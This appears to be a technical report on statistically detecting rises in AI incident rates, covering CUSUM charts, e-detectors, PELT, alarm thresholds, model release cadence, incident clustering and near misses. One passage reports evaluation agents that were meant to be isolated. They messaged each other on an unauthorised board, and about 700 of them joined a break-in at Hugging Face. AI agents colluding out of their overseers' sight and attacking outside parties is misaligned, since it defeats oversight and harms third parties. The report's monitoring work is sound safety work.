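All these calculations become unreliable if incidents come in clusters. Suppose the example system still averages 0.5 incidents a month, but they always come in pairs because each fault harms two people in separate events. The likelihood ratio 3^X/e then averages 2.7 a month instead of 1. The running product therefore grows on average even though the incident rate has not changed, and the guarantee of 120 months no longer holds.

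An *e-detector* replaces the likelihood ratio with a quantity that needs weaker assumptions. Each month's data give an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 as long as the rate has not risen. The analyst combines these values the way a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts procedure combines likelihood ratios. An alarm threshold of 120 again guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 120 months. Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo described this method in 2024.

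For the example system, X + 0.5 is a valid e-value. Its average is 1 when the average count is 0.5, whatever the distribution of the counts, so the guarantee holds even if incidents come in pairs. It also holds if the months are not independent, as long as the expected count for the next month, given everything that has happened so far, is never above 0.5.

The weaker assumptions make detection slower. In the worked example, the CUSUM raises an alarm in month 17. A running product of X + 0.5 that resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1 reaches 62 in that month and 92 in month 18, still below the threshold of 120. At the tripled rate, evidence from this e-value builds up about 27% more slowly on average than evidence from the Poisson likelihood ratio. The operator still has to know the baseline, or at least an upper limit for it.

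A chart can also monitor whether the Poisson model still fits. Weiß designed charts that respond to the shape of the distribution as well as its average. With a baseline of two incidents per period, one of them took an average of 35 periods to signal a variance two thirds larger than under the Poisson model, compared with 95 for an ordinary EWMA. But when the counts stayed Poisson and their average rose slightly, the same chart took 560 periods to signal, longer than the average of 370 periods between its false alarms. It can therefore supplement a chart for the incident rate but not replace it.

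If one incident makes others more likely, as when a successful misuse attracts imitators, the model can include this dependence. Li and colleagues use a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. If each event directly triggers two thirds of another event on average, the long-run rate is three times the rate of untriggered events. Incidents could therefore triple without more new faults if triggering rose from zero to that level. Their method looks for such changes in how strongly events trigger each other.

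Recent work also covers changes in the kind of incident. *Online Change Point Detection for Multivariate Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes Time Series* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats each event as a point with several coordinates, such as location and magnitude. Its algorithm compares the pattern of recent points with the earlier pattern and allows for dependence over time. The paper applies the algorithm to earthquakes, but it could in principle detect that harm has moved from one group of users to another while the total stays the same.

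To estimate a pattern, the method first needs a training period without a change. This takes many more events than estimating a single rate, and half an incident a month is far too few. The method also guarantees a limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm, which is stricter than allowing one false alarm in ten years and generally means a longer delay.

### Dating a change after the fact

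Retrospective methods divide a completed record into periods with different rates. One of the most widely used is PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley published in 2012. In its common form, PELT scores each segment by summing the squared differences between the segment's counts and their average, then adds a fixed penalty for each change point. It finds the division with the lowest total, and saves time by discarding dates that can no longer be part of the best division.

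The 18 months of the worked example have a cost of 13.8 as a single segment. Splitting them after month 12 lowers the cost by 5.4, to 8.3. PELT therefore places a change point there if the penalty is 3, but finds no change if the penalty is 6. Splitting after month 10 instead gives a cost of 8.4, only slightly higher than the cost for the correct date.

PELT's penalty does not directly set the average time between false alarms. If an operator reran PELT every month with a penalty of 3, a single month with three incidents would usually create a new segment. At the baseline rate, such a month occurs about once every six years, and other chance patterns would cause more false alarms.

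Abraham and colleagues used PELT to study deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They first adjusted the monthly counts for Google searches and for the availability of deepfake tools, which they estimated from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. PELT then detected a break in March 2022. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023, so the researchers conclude that the risk changed about a year before the counts showed it.

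This does not show that anyone could have detected the change in 2022. PELT had 43 months of data from after the break began. The researchers also fitted the adjustment to the whole period, so even the adjusted value for March 2022 depends on what happened up to 2025.

Someone watching at the time would have had little evidence of a rise. The database averaged 0.3 deepfake incidents a month from July 2020 to September 2021 and 0.7 from October 2021 to December 2022. At the later rate, the six months from March 2022 would have about four incidents, compared with about two at the earlier rate. Even at the earlier rate, chance alone would produce four or more incidents in 11% of six-month periods. Nearly all deepfake incidents since 2021 entered the database within four months, so late reporting was not the main obstacle.

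The date of the break also depends on the settings.

| Setting | Date of the break |
|---|---|
| Main analysis (penalty of 3.0) | March 2022 |
| Penalty of 1.0 | October 2021 and January 2023, with none in March 2022 |
| Older GitHub popularity loses half its weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Older GitHub popularity loses half its weight in 24 months | September 2021 |

The last row is puzzling because the main analysis also uses 24 months and the same penalty. The researchers emphasise that every version shows a move from low to high risk, and that finding is more secure than the date of the move. But in the version with a penalty of 1.0, the adjusted risk is almost back to its long-run average from February 2025 onwards, while the raw count reaches its highest level, 13.2 a month. Any conclusion about whether the rise was permanent therefore depends partly on how well GitHub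 popularity measures the use of deepfake tools.

From January 2023 the count averaged 6.7 a month, and a CUSUM on the raw numbers would probably have raised an alarm within a month or two. That alarm would have come about ten months after the date PELT assigned to the change. To learn whether the adjustments could have given an earlier warning, the researchers would have to repeat the whole analysis for each month of 2022, using only the data available at the time, and count the false alarms in earlier years.

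## Setting the alarm threshold, and the shortest delay possible

No rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM. That delay depends on the interval and on how much evidence each month's data provides once the rate has risen.

### The limit on detection delay

If the false-alarm interval is G months, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

ln(G)/I, where I = r1 ln(r1/r0) - (r1 - r0)

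The quantity I is the average evidence gained per month after the change, measured by the log-likelihood ratio. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As in the CUSUM, each incident adds ln(r1/r0) to the evidence and each month subtracts r1 - r0.

When the example system's rate triples to 1.5 incidents a month, each incident adds 1.10 to the evidence and each month subtracts 1. The evidence therefore grows by 1.65 - 1, or about 0.65, a month.

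An alarm threshold of about ln(G) guarantees a false-alarm interval of G. For G = 120, the threshold is 4.79. If evidence accumulates at 0.65 a month, it takes 7.4 months to reach that threshold.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the limit to Lorden's work in 1971 and a more general proof by Tze Leung Lai in 1998. It is a first-order result, so it becomes accurate only as G grows very large. For a Poisson rate, the exact minimum can also be calculated, because El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2015), in *Minimax Optimality in Robust Detection of a Disorder Time in Poisson Rate*, proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal when the operator updates it continuously. They measured delays and false alarms in numbers of events, which are proportional to time at a constant rate. The last two columns below therefore give the true minimum for the worst-case average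 delay, calculated for a CUSUM designed for each size of rise.

| Rise from 0.5 incidents a month | ln(120)/I | Incidents by then | Exact minimum | Incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 1.0 | 25 months | 25 | 11 months | 11 |
| Triples to 1.5 | 7.4 months | 11 | 4.8 months | 7 |
| Fivefold, to 2.5 | 2.4 months | 6 | 2.0 months | 5 |
| Tenfold, to 5.0 | 0.7 months | 3 | 0.7 months | 4 |

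When the rate doubles, the simple formula gives more than twice the true delay. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky give a sharper version that adds constants to ln(G) before dividing by I. The constants do not grow with G, but when I is small, they change the result by many months. The simple formula's result also depends on the unit of time. With G in days and I per day, it gives almost 13 months for a tripled rate instead of 7.4.

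The formula has little theoretical support for the shortest delays, because it describes evidence that builds up over many periods, not an alarm after three or four incidents. Its close agreement for the tenfold rise is partly luck. An operator who counts incidents only at the end of each month could not achieve a delay of 0.7 months anyway.

The formula is more useful for estimating how the delay changes with G. Halme and Koivunen simulated measurements whose average shifted by half a standard deviation, and the delay grew in proportion to ln(G), with a slope of 1/I as the theory predicts. For a tripled rate, doubling G adds about one month (0.69/0.65). The CUSUM in the previous section had a false-alarm interval of 780 months and a delay of 8.0 months. Lowering the interval to 120 months should shorten the delay by 2.9 months, to 5.1 months, which agrees with the exact figure of a little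 over five months for monthly counts.

### Why better statistics cannot remove the delay

The exact minimum delay applies to an operator who knows the old and new rates, hears of every incident immediately and uses the best possible chart. Even this operator takes 11 months to detect a doubled rate. About half of the 11 incidents in that time would not have happened at the old rate.

Rarer incidents make the delay even longer. If the baseline were one incident every 20 months and the rate tripled, the best chart with a false-alarm interval of 120 months would take about 20 months to raise an alarm. More computing power would not shorten this delay, because only about three incidents would occur in those 20 months.

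Monitoring works much faster when each observation carries more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same limit to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. It estimates that 33 measurements at each token (a word or part of a word) together provide about 3.5 units of evidence. The example system provides less than a fifth of that in a month.

An uncertain baseline lengthens the delay. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a limit of the same form for cases where the operator knows only a class of possible distributions before the change. In that limit, *I* is the evidence against the member of the class that is hardest to tell apart from the new distribution. If the baseline could be as high as 0.87, as two years of data might allow, a rise to 1.5 supplies 0.19 units a month, compared with 0.65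 if the baseline is known to be 0.5. A doubling from that known baseline also supplies about 0.19.

### Choosing the false-alarm interval from costs

The operator of the example system tolerates one false alarm in 120 months, but has not said why. In the 1960s Shiryaev treated the choice as a matter of cost, with one penalty for a false alarm and another for each period of delay. An operator can apply the same idea by measuring both in serious incidents. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, as a multiple of the harm done by one serious incident, and let q be the expected number of real rises per month. The average monthly cost is then approximately

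C/G + q(r1 - r0) × ln(G)/I

The first term is the cost of false alarms, which falls as G grows. The second is the harm from extra incidents before detection, which rises with G. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives the cheapest interval:

G = C × I/(q(r1 - r0))

Suppose that investigating a false alarm and briefly suspending the service does half as much harm as one serious incident, and that the rate triples about once every five years. Then C is 0.5, q is 1/60 and r1 - r0 is 1, so G = 0.5 × 0.65 × 60, or about 19 months.

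The exact delays show what the shorter interval gains. Over ten years, with two real rises:

| False-alarm interval | Cost of false alarms | Extra incidents before detection | Total, in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 months | 0.5 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| 19 months | 3.1 | 4.9 | 8.0 |

The total hardly changes for any interval between about 19 and 35 months, so the operator does not need a precise estimate of how much harm a false alarm does relative to an incident. An interval of 120 months is well outside that range, and with rises this frequent it would be the right choice only if a false alarm did as much harm as three serious incidents. An operator who has picked a round number such as ten years can use the formula this way to work out how harmful a false alarm would have to be to justify it.

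Not everyone will accept weighing a suspended service against an injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that placing unlike harms on one severity scale involves value judgements, and that where a threshold is set determines whose harm gets attention. The same applies here. Operators make that judgement whenever they choose a threshold, and writing down C at least lets others dispute it.

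The formula also assumes that each month of delay does the same harm. The harm may instead grow, for example when users copy a successful misuse. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor for penalties that grow by a factor β with each period of delay. The best rule in that case is a CUSUM that adds ln(β) to the evidence every period. If harm grew by 20% a month, the example chart would subtract 0.74 incidents a month instead of 0.91, and its threshold would have to rise to keep the same false-alarm interval.

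Some organisations may prefer to limit the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period. Reducing the chance of a false alarm within ten years from 63% to 10% requires an average interval between false alarms of about 1,140 months instead of 120, which adds roughly three and a half months to the delay in detecting a tripled incident rate. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a limit on the delay for this case too, which again grows with the logarithm of the required reliability.

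### Graded alarms

With a single threshold, the operator has to respond to weak and strong evidence in the same way. An inquiry costs much less than suspending a service, so the operator can reasonably start one on weaker evidence. To do this, the operator can set two thresholds on the same CUSUM, a lower one for starting an inquiry and a higher one for suspending the service.

| Alarm level | Threshold for S | False-alarm interval | Average delay after the rate triples | What would trigger it, starting from S = 0 |
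|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start an inquiry | 1.67 | 12 months | 2.0 months | 2 incidents within 11 days, or 3 within 44 days |
| Restrict deployment | 3.39 | 120 months | 4.8 months | 4 incidents within 20 days, or 5 within 54 days |

The lower threshold gives staff almost three months to look for a cause before the higher one is reached. If they find a faulty update, they can withdraw it without waiting for more incidents. The drawback is about ten unnecessary inquiries in ten years.

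The two thresholds are useful only if they lead to different actions, which the operator should agree on in advance. An operator who restricts deployment at the lower threshold has chosen a false-alarm interval of one year. The three months are lost if the operator ignores inquiries because most are false alarms.

Gomez and colleagues built a scheme for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. It uses eight criteria to sort each incident into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". They applied the criteria to ten incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". This test illustrates how such a scheme works but doesn't measure its error rate, because the researchers chose the incidents and judged them against their own criteria. They say that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

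Their scheme grades incidents or groups of related incidents, whereas the CUSUM grades evidence about the rate. They found that grading incidents works badly for widespread harms with no clear beginning, such as psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. If such a harm counts as a trigger, the scheme is always triggered, and if it doesn't, the scheme misses the harm. For these cases they propose monitoring against a tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses, and acting on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. They add that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to establish reliable baselines.

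### Monitoring many series at once

A company may monitor 50 products or regions separately. If the series are independent and each averages one false alarm every ten years, together they produce five a year. The staff who investigate alarms would then get a false one every ten or eleven weeks, even though each series meets its own false-alarm target.

Stricter thresholds would reduce the number of false alarms. To average one false alarm in ten years across all 50 series, each series needs a false-alarm interval of 6,000 months, which is 50 times longer than if it were monitored alone. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of this interval. For series like the example system, the stricter threshold adds ln(50)/I, or about six months, to the time needed to detect a tripled rate, which more than doubles the delay of 4.8 months.

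Pooling adds the series together, and it works well if the same change affects most of them. Fifty series at 0.5 incidents a month have a combined baseline of 25 a month, with a standard deviation of five. If all of them triple, the average total rises to 75, which an operator would notice within days. If only one triples, the average total rises to 26, and chance variation hides the increase.

A compromise is to run a CUSUM for each series and raise an alarm when the sum of the CUSUM statistics passes a threshold. Halme and Koivunen report that this works well even if the change reaches the series at different times. Li and colleagues combine evidence across a network to detect changes too weak to see at any one point.

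The best way to combine series depends on how many of them change, which the operator rarely knows. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated series, keeping the total evidence per period the same whether one series changed or all of them did. Methods designed for changes in a few series were fastest when only one changed. As more series changed, those methods lost their advantage, and a method that shrinks all its estimates of change towards zero became more competitive. The simulated measurements followed a bell curve, so the size of these differences may not be the same for counts of rare incidents.

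Not knowing the new rate in each series can add more to the required evidence than the false-alarm requirement does. For K series with unknown changes, the required evidence grows from ln(G) to roughly ln(G) + (K/2) ln(ln(G)). With 50 series and G = 120, the first term is 4.8 and the second is 39. The formula is only accurate for very large G, but it suggests that a flexible chart for 50 series would be very slow. An operator with few incidents is better off looking for one or two specific patterns, such as the same proportional rise in every series.

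*False-discovery control* limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. Whether five false alarms a year are too many depends on how many real rises the charts also find. If each of the 50 series has a real rise every five years, there are ten real alarms a year, and a third of all alarms are false. If each has one every 50 years, there is one real alarm a year, and about 83% of all alarms are false.

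A Bayesian monitor makes it simple to limit the share of alarms that are false. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the probability of a change in a series reaches 80%, at most 20% of alarms are false on average. But this limit holds only if the operator has assumed the right frequency of changes.

Strict control without such an assumption makes detection much slower. If no series ever changes, every alarm is false, so a single alarm makes the false share 100%. To keep the average share below 10% in every possible case, the chance of *ever* raising an alarm in 50 unchanged series must therefore stay below 10%, however long monitoring lasts. Halme and Koivunen explain that existing methods do this with thresholds that rise over time, so changes that come late take longest to detect. A criterion proposed in 2025 relaxes this requirement by allowing a larger false share the longer monitoring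 continues.

False-discovery control suits a company with hundreds of products and frequent real changes, where a false alarm takes only some staff time. For severe incidents in a few systems, stricter thresholds are easier to justify, with a pooled chart alongside them for faults that affect every system. Dividing the data further is rarely worthwhile. If the operator split the example system's 0.5 incidents a month equally between 50 types of harm, each type would have one incident about every eight years.

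### When the shortest delay is too long

An operator who can accept only two extra incidents after the incident rate triples has to detect the change within two months. On the example system's data, that means accepting a false alarm about once a year. An operator who can accept neither more extra incidents nor that many false alarms needs other kinds of evidence or has to act on less evidence.

Operators can get more evidence by sharing data. Suppose four companies run systems like the example, all built on the same model, and a faulty update triples the rate in all of them. If each company waits for its own alarm, the delay is 4.8 months and there are about 19 extra incidents in total. A pooled chart with the same false-alarm interval would detect the rise in about 1.7 months, after about seven extra incidents. This gain disappears if the fault affects only one company. Gomez and colleagues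 think reliable baselines will probably require data from several developers too.

If use of a single system quadruples, incidents arrive four times as fast and the alarm comes sooner, but about as many people are harmed before the alarm, so more use does not have the same benefit.

Operators can also monitor precursor events, which are more frequent than serious incidents and can supply more evidence per month if they rise and fall with serious incidents. Running the old and new versions at the same time and comparing them can also supply more evidence per month, if the two versions face similar use.

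The remaining option is to restrict a system as a precaution, without statistical proof that its incident rate has risen. Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a developer's loss of control over a system. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. They argue that escalating this early is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the warning and the harm that follows.

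Precaution can restrict a useful system because of a single misleading event. A short list of triggers, written in advance, limits that risk. For most failures, an operator can still weigh false alarms against further incidents. But if even one incident would be unacceptable, a chart of the incident rate cannot prevent it, because the chart records incidents only after the harm has happened.

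## Frequent model updates and incidents with a shared cause

The methods described so far mostly assume that a system stays the same until its risk changes and that incidents happen independently. Deployed AI often breaks both assumptions. Developers replace the model behind a service every few months, and thousands of copies of one model can fail in the same way at the same time.

### How often developers replace their models

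OpenAI's *Changelog* lists seven main models in 13 months. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and, on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. The gaps between releases averaged 65 days and ranged from 28 to 98. Anthropic's pace looks similar. The earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* for Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 are 73 to 111 days apart, which suggests a new Opus model about every three months.

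For the example system, the simple formula gives a delay of about seven months in detecting a tripled incident rate, and even the best chart takes 4.8 months. At OpenAI's release pace, two or three new models would come out before the alarm. A two-year baseline would cover about 11 models, and the newest users would never have used most of them.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI offers developers the model name "chat-latest", which points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed the underlying model four times between 5 May and 7 October 2026. In September 2026 it also fixed an image-processing bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised developers who use images to rerun their tests.

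Model versions stay available long after newer ones are released. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice before retiring Claude Opus 4.5. Cloud platforms run by Anthropic's partners set their own retirement dates, so the same version can last longer on one platform than on another.

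A company that builds on a fixed version therefore has time to detect a tripled rate, but not to measure the baseline rate precisely. In 16 months, the example system would have about eight incidents, which is consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 1.0 a month.

### What to do with the baseline at a release

An operator can restart the chart at each release to judge each version only on its own incidents. This suits a release that changes the system completely, but it leaves very little data, since the example system has about one incident in 65 days at the baseline rate. Suppose the operator keeps 0.5 incidents a month as the standard and raises an alarm at four incidents within a version's 65 days. The alarm would catch only 40% of versions with a tripled rate and would give a false alarm every seven and a half years. An alarm at five incidents would meet the operator's requirement of one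 false alarm in ten years, but would catch only 22%.

Restarting the monitoring at each release also hides a gradual rise. If six releases over about a year each raise the rate by 20%, the rate triples (1.2^6 ≈ 3.0), although no single release looks much worse than the one before.

The operator can also carry over the old baseline but give it less weight. Suppose earlier versions had 12 incidents in 24 months. If the operator gives this record a quarter of its full weight for the new version, it counts as three incidents in six months. The estimate is still 0.5 incidents a month, but it is less certain, so the same number of new incidents is weaker evidence of a rise.

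| Baseline used for the new version | Chance of four or more incidents in its first two months if the risk has not changed |
|---|---|
| Known to be exactly 0.5 a month | 1.9% |
| Full record: 12 incidents in 24 months | 2.4% |
| Record at quarter weight: 3 incidents in 6 months | 3.8% |

The weight is a judgement about how similar the versions are. An operator with several past releases can check it by comparing their incident rates, but the check is weak when there is only one incident per version.

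The operator can also monitor the whole service against a fixed baseline, whichever model is running. This shows whether people are being harmed more often, and it can detect a rise spread over many releases. However, it reacts slowly while a new version has only a small share of use. If a version with triple the risk handles 10% of conversations, the rate for the whole service rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 a month. It makes sense to continue this monitoring through every release and to compare versions separately.

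### Release dates as candidate change points

Frequent releases also help, because the operator knows that the risk is most likely to have changed at a release. An earlier section showed that an analyst who picks the dividing line after seeing eight incidents has about a 21% chance of finding a "significant" rise when there is none. If the operator instead uses one release date as the dividing line, fixed before the incidents occurred, the chance is at most 5%. Testing three release dates raises the limit to 15%, unless the operator requires a p-value below 1.7% for each.

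A Bayesian monitor can use release dates. In the 18-month worked example, the monitor gave every month a 1% chance of being the first at the tripled rate. Suppose the operator releases a new version every six months, including one at the start of month 13, when the rate tripled. If the monitor gives each release month a 6% chance and other months none, the average is still 1% a month. The probability of a change is then 74% instead of 64% at the end of month 15, and 91% instead of 87% at the end of month 17.

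The gain is modest, and the other months need some probability too, because users may discover a new way to misuse a model long after its release, and developers change safety filters, tools and instructions between releases. The operator should log all of these changes, because an unlogged change cannot be tested as a possible cause.

### Comparing two versions at the same time

The operator can learn more by running the old and new versions side by side. Suppose the new version handles 10% of otherwise similar traffic and accounts for three of the next four serious incidents. If the versions are equally safe, each incident has a 10% chance of involving the new one. By the binomial formula used earlier for two periods, the probability of three or more out of four is

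4 × 0.1^3 × 0.9 + 0.1^4 = 0.0037, or about 0.4%

This comparison needs no baseline. Growth in use, press attention or a new reporting button affects both versions, so none of them can explain the difference, provided that staff look equally hard for incidents in both. The size of the difference is very uncertain, however. The best estimate is that the new version is 27 times as risky as the old one, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 1,400 times.

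A much smaller increase in risk would usually go unnoticed, as the table shows for the example system.

| Risk of the new version relative to the old | Average time until four incidents | Chance that the new version causes three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 8.0 months | 0.4% |
| 3 times | 6.7 months | 5% |
| 10 times | 4.2 months | 35% |
| 30 times | 2.1 months | 77% |

As with any repeated test, the 0.4% holds only if the operator decides in advance to compare after four incidents.

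### Staged rollout

Software companies often use canary deployments, in which they release a new version to a small share of users first and expand it in stages. The main benefit is that a fault harms fewer people before anyone notices it. In the example system, a version with triple the risk causes one extra incident a month when everyone uses it, but 0.1 when 10% of users do.

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a sudden full release of faulty software that reactivated old code. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) estimates that canary deployment, better testing and procedures for reversing a release would have cut the expected loss to $45 million. But Srivastava and Sah assume these measures lower the chance of failure from 98% to 10%, and they derive the 98% from this one loss. If losses were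 proportional to the share of trading on the new software, a 10% rollout would have cost about $44 million even without faster detection.

Rare incidents take longer to appear than Knight Capital's losses, which were visible within minutes, so a short trial at low use can give false reassurance. A new version 30 times as risky as the old one would still have a 50% chance of completing two weeks at 10% of traffic without a serious incident.

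Sending a larger share of traffic to the new version provides evidence faster but causes more harm if that version is riskier. If it has triple the risk, moving it from 10% to 50% of traffic more than doubles the evidence gained each month from comparing the versions, and multiplies the extra incidents by five. An operator can therefore use the early stages to catch very large increases in risk, but a stage with few or no incidents does not rule out a smaller increase.

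The comparison can also mislead if the versions serve different users or tasks. Suppose all serious incidents come from long agent tasks, which make up 20% of traffic. The new version handles 30% of these tasks but only 5% of everything else, or 10% of all traffic. If the versions are equally safe, the new one will cause 30% of incidents, and the chance that it causes at least three of four is 8.4%, rather than the 0.4% calculated from its share of all traffic.

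When customers choose the model themselves, they are likely to use different models for different tasks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "built for the hardest end-to-end work" and GPT-5.6 Luna as suited to high-volume tasks, so a raw comparison of their incident rates would mostly reflect what people use them for. Assigning users to models at random avoids this problem. Where that is impossible, the operator can compare the models within each type of task.

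Even a randomised comparison of two versions misses a fault in a component they share, such as a safety filter. Such a fault can show up only in the chart for the whole service.

### Counting events, agents or victims

Copies of the same model share its faults. A prompt that makes one copy give dangerous advice will probably work on the others. Agents that can communicate may also act together.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

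This breach could count as one event, 700 agents or one victim organisation. A count limited to deployed systems would leave it out, and whether the law required anyone to report it is a separate question. If the example system counted agents, a similar attack would add as many incidents in a few days as the baseline predicts for 1,400 months. The chart would raise an alarm, but the size of the increase would depend more on how many agents were running than on how often such attacks begin.

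The earlier rule of counting each event once also works here, because the purpose is to learn how often something starts to go wrong. The numbers of agents and victims measure severity. An event adds only one to a CUSUM, however many agents take part, so the response to an attack on this scale should depend on its severity and not wait for the chart.

Deciding what to count is harder when the copies do not communicate. If a faulty update leads 20 customers' agents to delete important files in unrelated places, there are 20 events with one cause. Counting causes would bring the record closer to the Poisson model, but staff often learn only after an investigation that incidents share a cause. An operator can chart events immediately and label their causes later.

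If those 20 events set off an alarm, calling it false would be unhelpful even if the long-run rate of new faults is unchanged, because people are being harmed and the operator can stop the harm by fixing one fault. Alarm limits wide enough to ignore such clusters would delay the repair.

### How clustering widens the limits

Under the Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. If causes arise independently and each produces M incidents at about the same time, the ratio becomes

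variance/mean = (average of M²)/(average of M)

When every cause produces two incidents, the ratio is 2. When 99 of 100 events involve one agent each and the remaining event involves 700, the ratio for the number of agents is about 613.

Abraham and colleagues report that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on autonomous vehicles and deepfakes. But when they counted each autonomous-vehicle incident once, by the date it occurred, the variance was 0.75 and the mean 0.62, a ratio of 1.2. The higher ratios seem to come from counting news reports by publication date. The 75 vehicle incidents had 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each. If all reports on an incident appeared in the same month, the formula would give a ratio of at least 7.5, even if the incidents were independent.

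A rising trend can also inflate the ratio of variance to mean. The deepfake count averaged 0.2 a month in the earliest period and 13.2 in the latest. Even if the counts within each of the researchers' five periods followed the Poisson model exactly, the differences between the periods' averages would make the overall variance nearly seven times the mean. After adjusting for time, search interest and the availability of deepfake tools, the researchers found a ratio of 1.85. An operator should therefore measure clustering over a period when the rate was stable, because a rising rate would widen the limits of the chart meant to detect it.

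A control limit three standard deviations above the mean grows with the square root of the ratio. The effect on the example system's 12-month total, which averages six, is as follows.

| Variance divided by mean | Alarm count in 12 months | Months until the expected total reaches it after the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 14 | 8 |
| 1.2 (vehicle incidents counted once) | 15 | 9 |
| 1.85 (deepfakes after adjustment) | 16 | 10 |
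| 12 | 32 | never |
| 14 | 34 | never |

The expected total levels off at 18, so applying the published 12 to 14 to a count of distinct incidents would make the chart nearly useless. Ignoring real clustering is also a mistake, because if incidents always came in pairs, the 12-month total would be 14 or more by chance in 3.4% of months, compared with 0.4% under the Poisson model.

### Negative binomial and self-exciting models

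The *negative binomial* distribution describes counts whose underlying rate varies at random, for example because an undiscovered fault raises the rate in some months. If the mean is m, the variance is m + αm², where α measures how much the rate varies. When α is 0, the distribution is Poisson.

For the example system with α = 0.5, the monthly variance is 1.25 times the mean. A CUSUM based on this distribution gives each incident less weight, because a month with many incidents is less surprising. After the rate triples, evidence accumulates at 0.47 units a month instead of 0.65, and the delay calculated with the simple formula grows from 7.4 to 10.2 months.

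Estimating α requires a long record. Even if incidents follow the Poisson model, the ratio of variance to mean in 24 months of data typically falls between 0.4 and 1.6. Narrowing this range to between 0.75 and 1.25 takes about ten years of monthly counts. The ratio of 1.2 for vehicle incidents, from 128 months, is therefore consistent with no clustering, and Abraham and colleagues found that the negative binomial fitted those data hardly better than the Poisson model.

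For deepfakes, α = 0.5 fitted best, but the researchers used 1.5 because lower values left too little variation for their change-point algorithm. At the average of 6.5 incidents a month after March 2022, that choice raises the assumed variance from about 28 to 70. Their main finding, a move from low to high risk, holds with either value.

In the *self-exciting* or Hawkes model mentioned earlier, the rate at time t is

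rate(t) = μ + sum over earlier incidents of b × e^(-c × time since that incident)

where μ is the rate of incidents that nothing triggered, b is the jump in the rate after each incident, and c determines how fast the effect fades. On average, each incident directly triggers b/c others, which is called the branching ratio. The long-run rate is μ/(1 - b/c).

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) models cyberattacks as a Hawkes process and cites work that also accounts for when software vulnerabilities are published. A published method for bypassing an AI system's safeguards could similarly set off a cluster of incidents.

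Telling such a process apart from independent incidents takes far more data than the example system has. In *A new method for augmenting short time series*, Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) simulated ten series of 30 events from each model. Single series were usually inconclusive, but pooling the ten from each model made the correct answer clear. At half an incident a month, the example system would take five years to produce 30 incidents and 50 years to produce 300.

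They then applied the method to pain reports from 39 people with sickle cell disease. Individually, 15% of the patients' records clearly supported the Hawkes model, and 74% did after the researchers pooled similar patients. The researchers warn that pooling series from different processes can give false support to a model. The estimated effect of each event faded within minutes, although patients were asked to report once a day. Some of the clustering may therefore come from several entries about the same pain. Duplicate reports of one AI incident could similarly look like self-excitation.

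Even with plentiful data, detecting self-excitation depends on the time scale. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) tested these models on alerts from systems that detect network attacks. Self-excitation was strongest in windows of one to two minutes and weakened quickly in longer ones. In those longer windows, a smoothly changing rate described the data about as well as self-excitation did. An operator who records only the month of each incident could not detect triggering that lasts for minutes or days.

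Abraham and colleagues considered Hawkes models but rejected them because the data were too sparse. An operator that averages half an incident a month has far less data than they had for deepfakes. It can write a rule for grouping linked incidents into one event, record exact times, and chart the events with the Poisson model. If two incidents turn out to have been caused by the same fault, staff should check every copy of the model for it immediately, whatever the chart shows.

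## Near misses and less severe failures as earlier evidence

Near misses are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. They usually happen more often than serious incidents, so they can provide evidence of a rising risk sooner, and before anyone is severely harmed.

Suppose the example system averages 0.5 serious incidents and five near misses a month at baseline, and the two rates always rise in the same proportion. Near misses then provide ten times as much evidence each month, so by the simple delay formula, detecting a doubled rate takes about 2.5 months with near misses instead of 25 with serious incidents.

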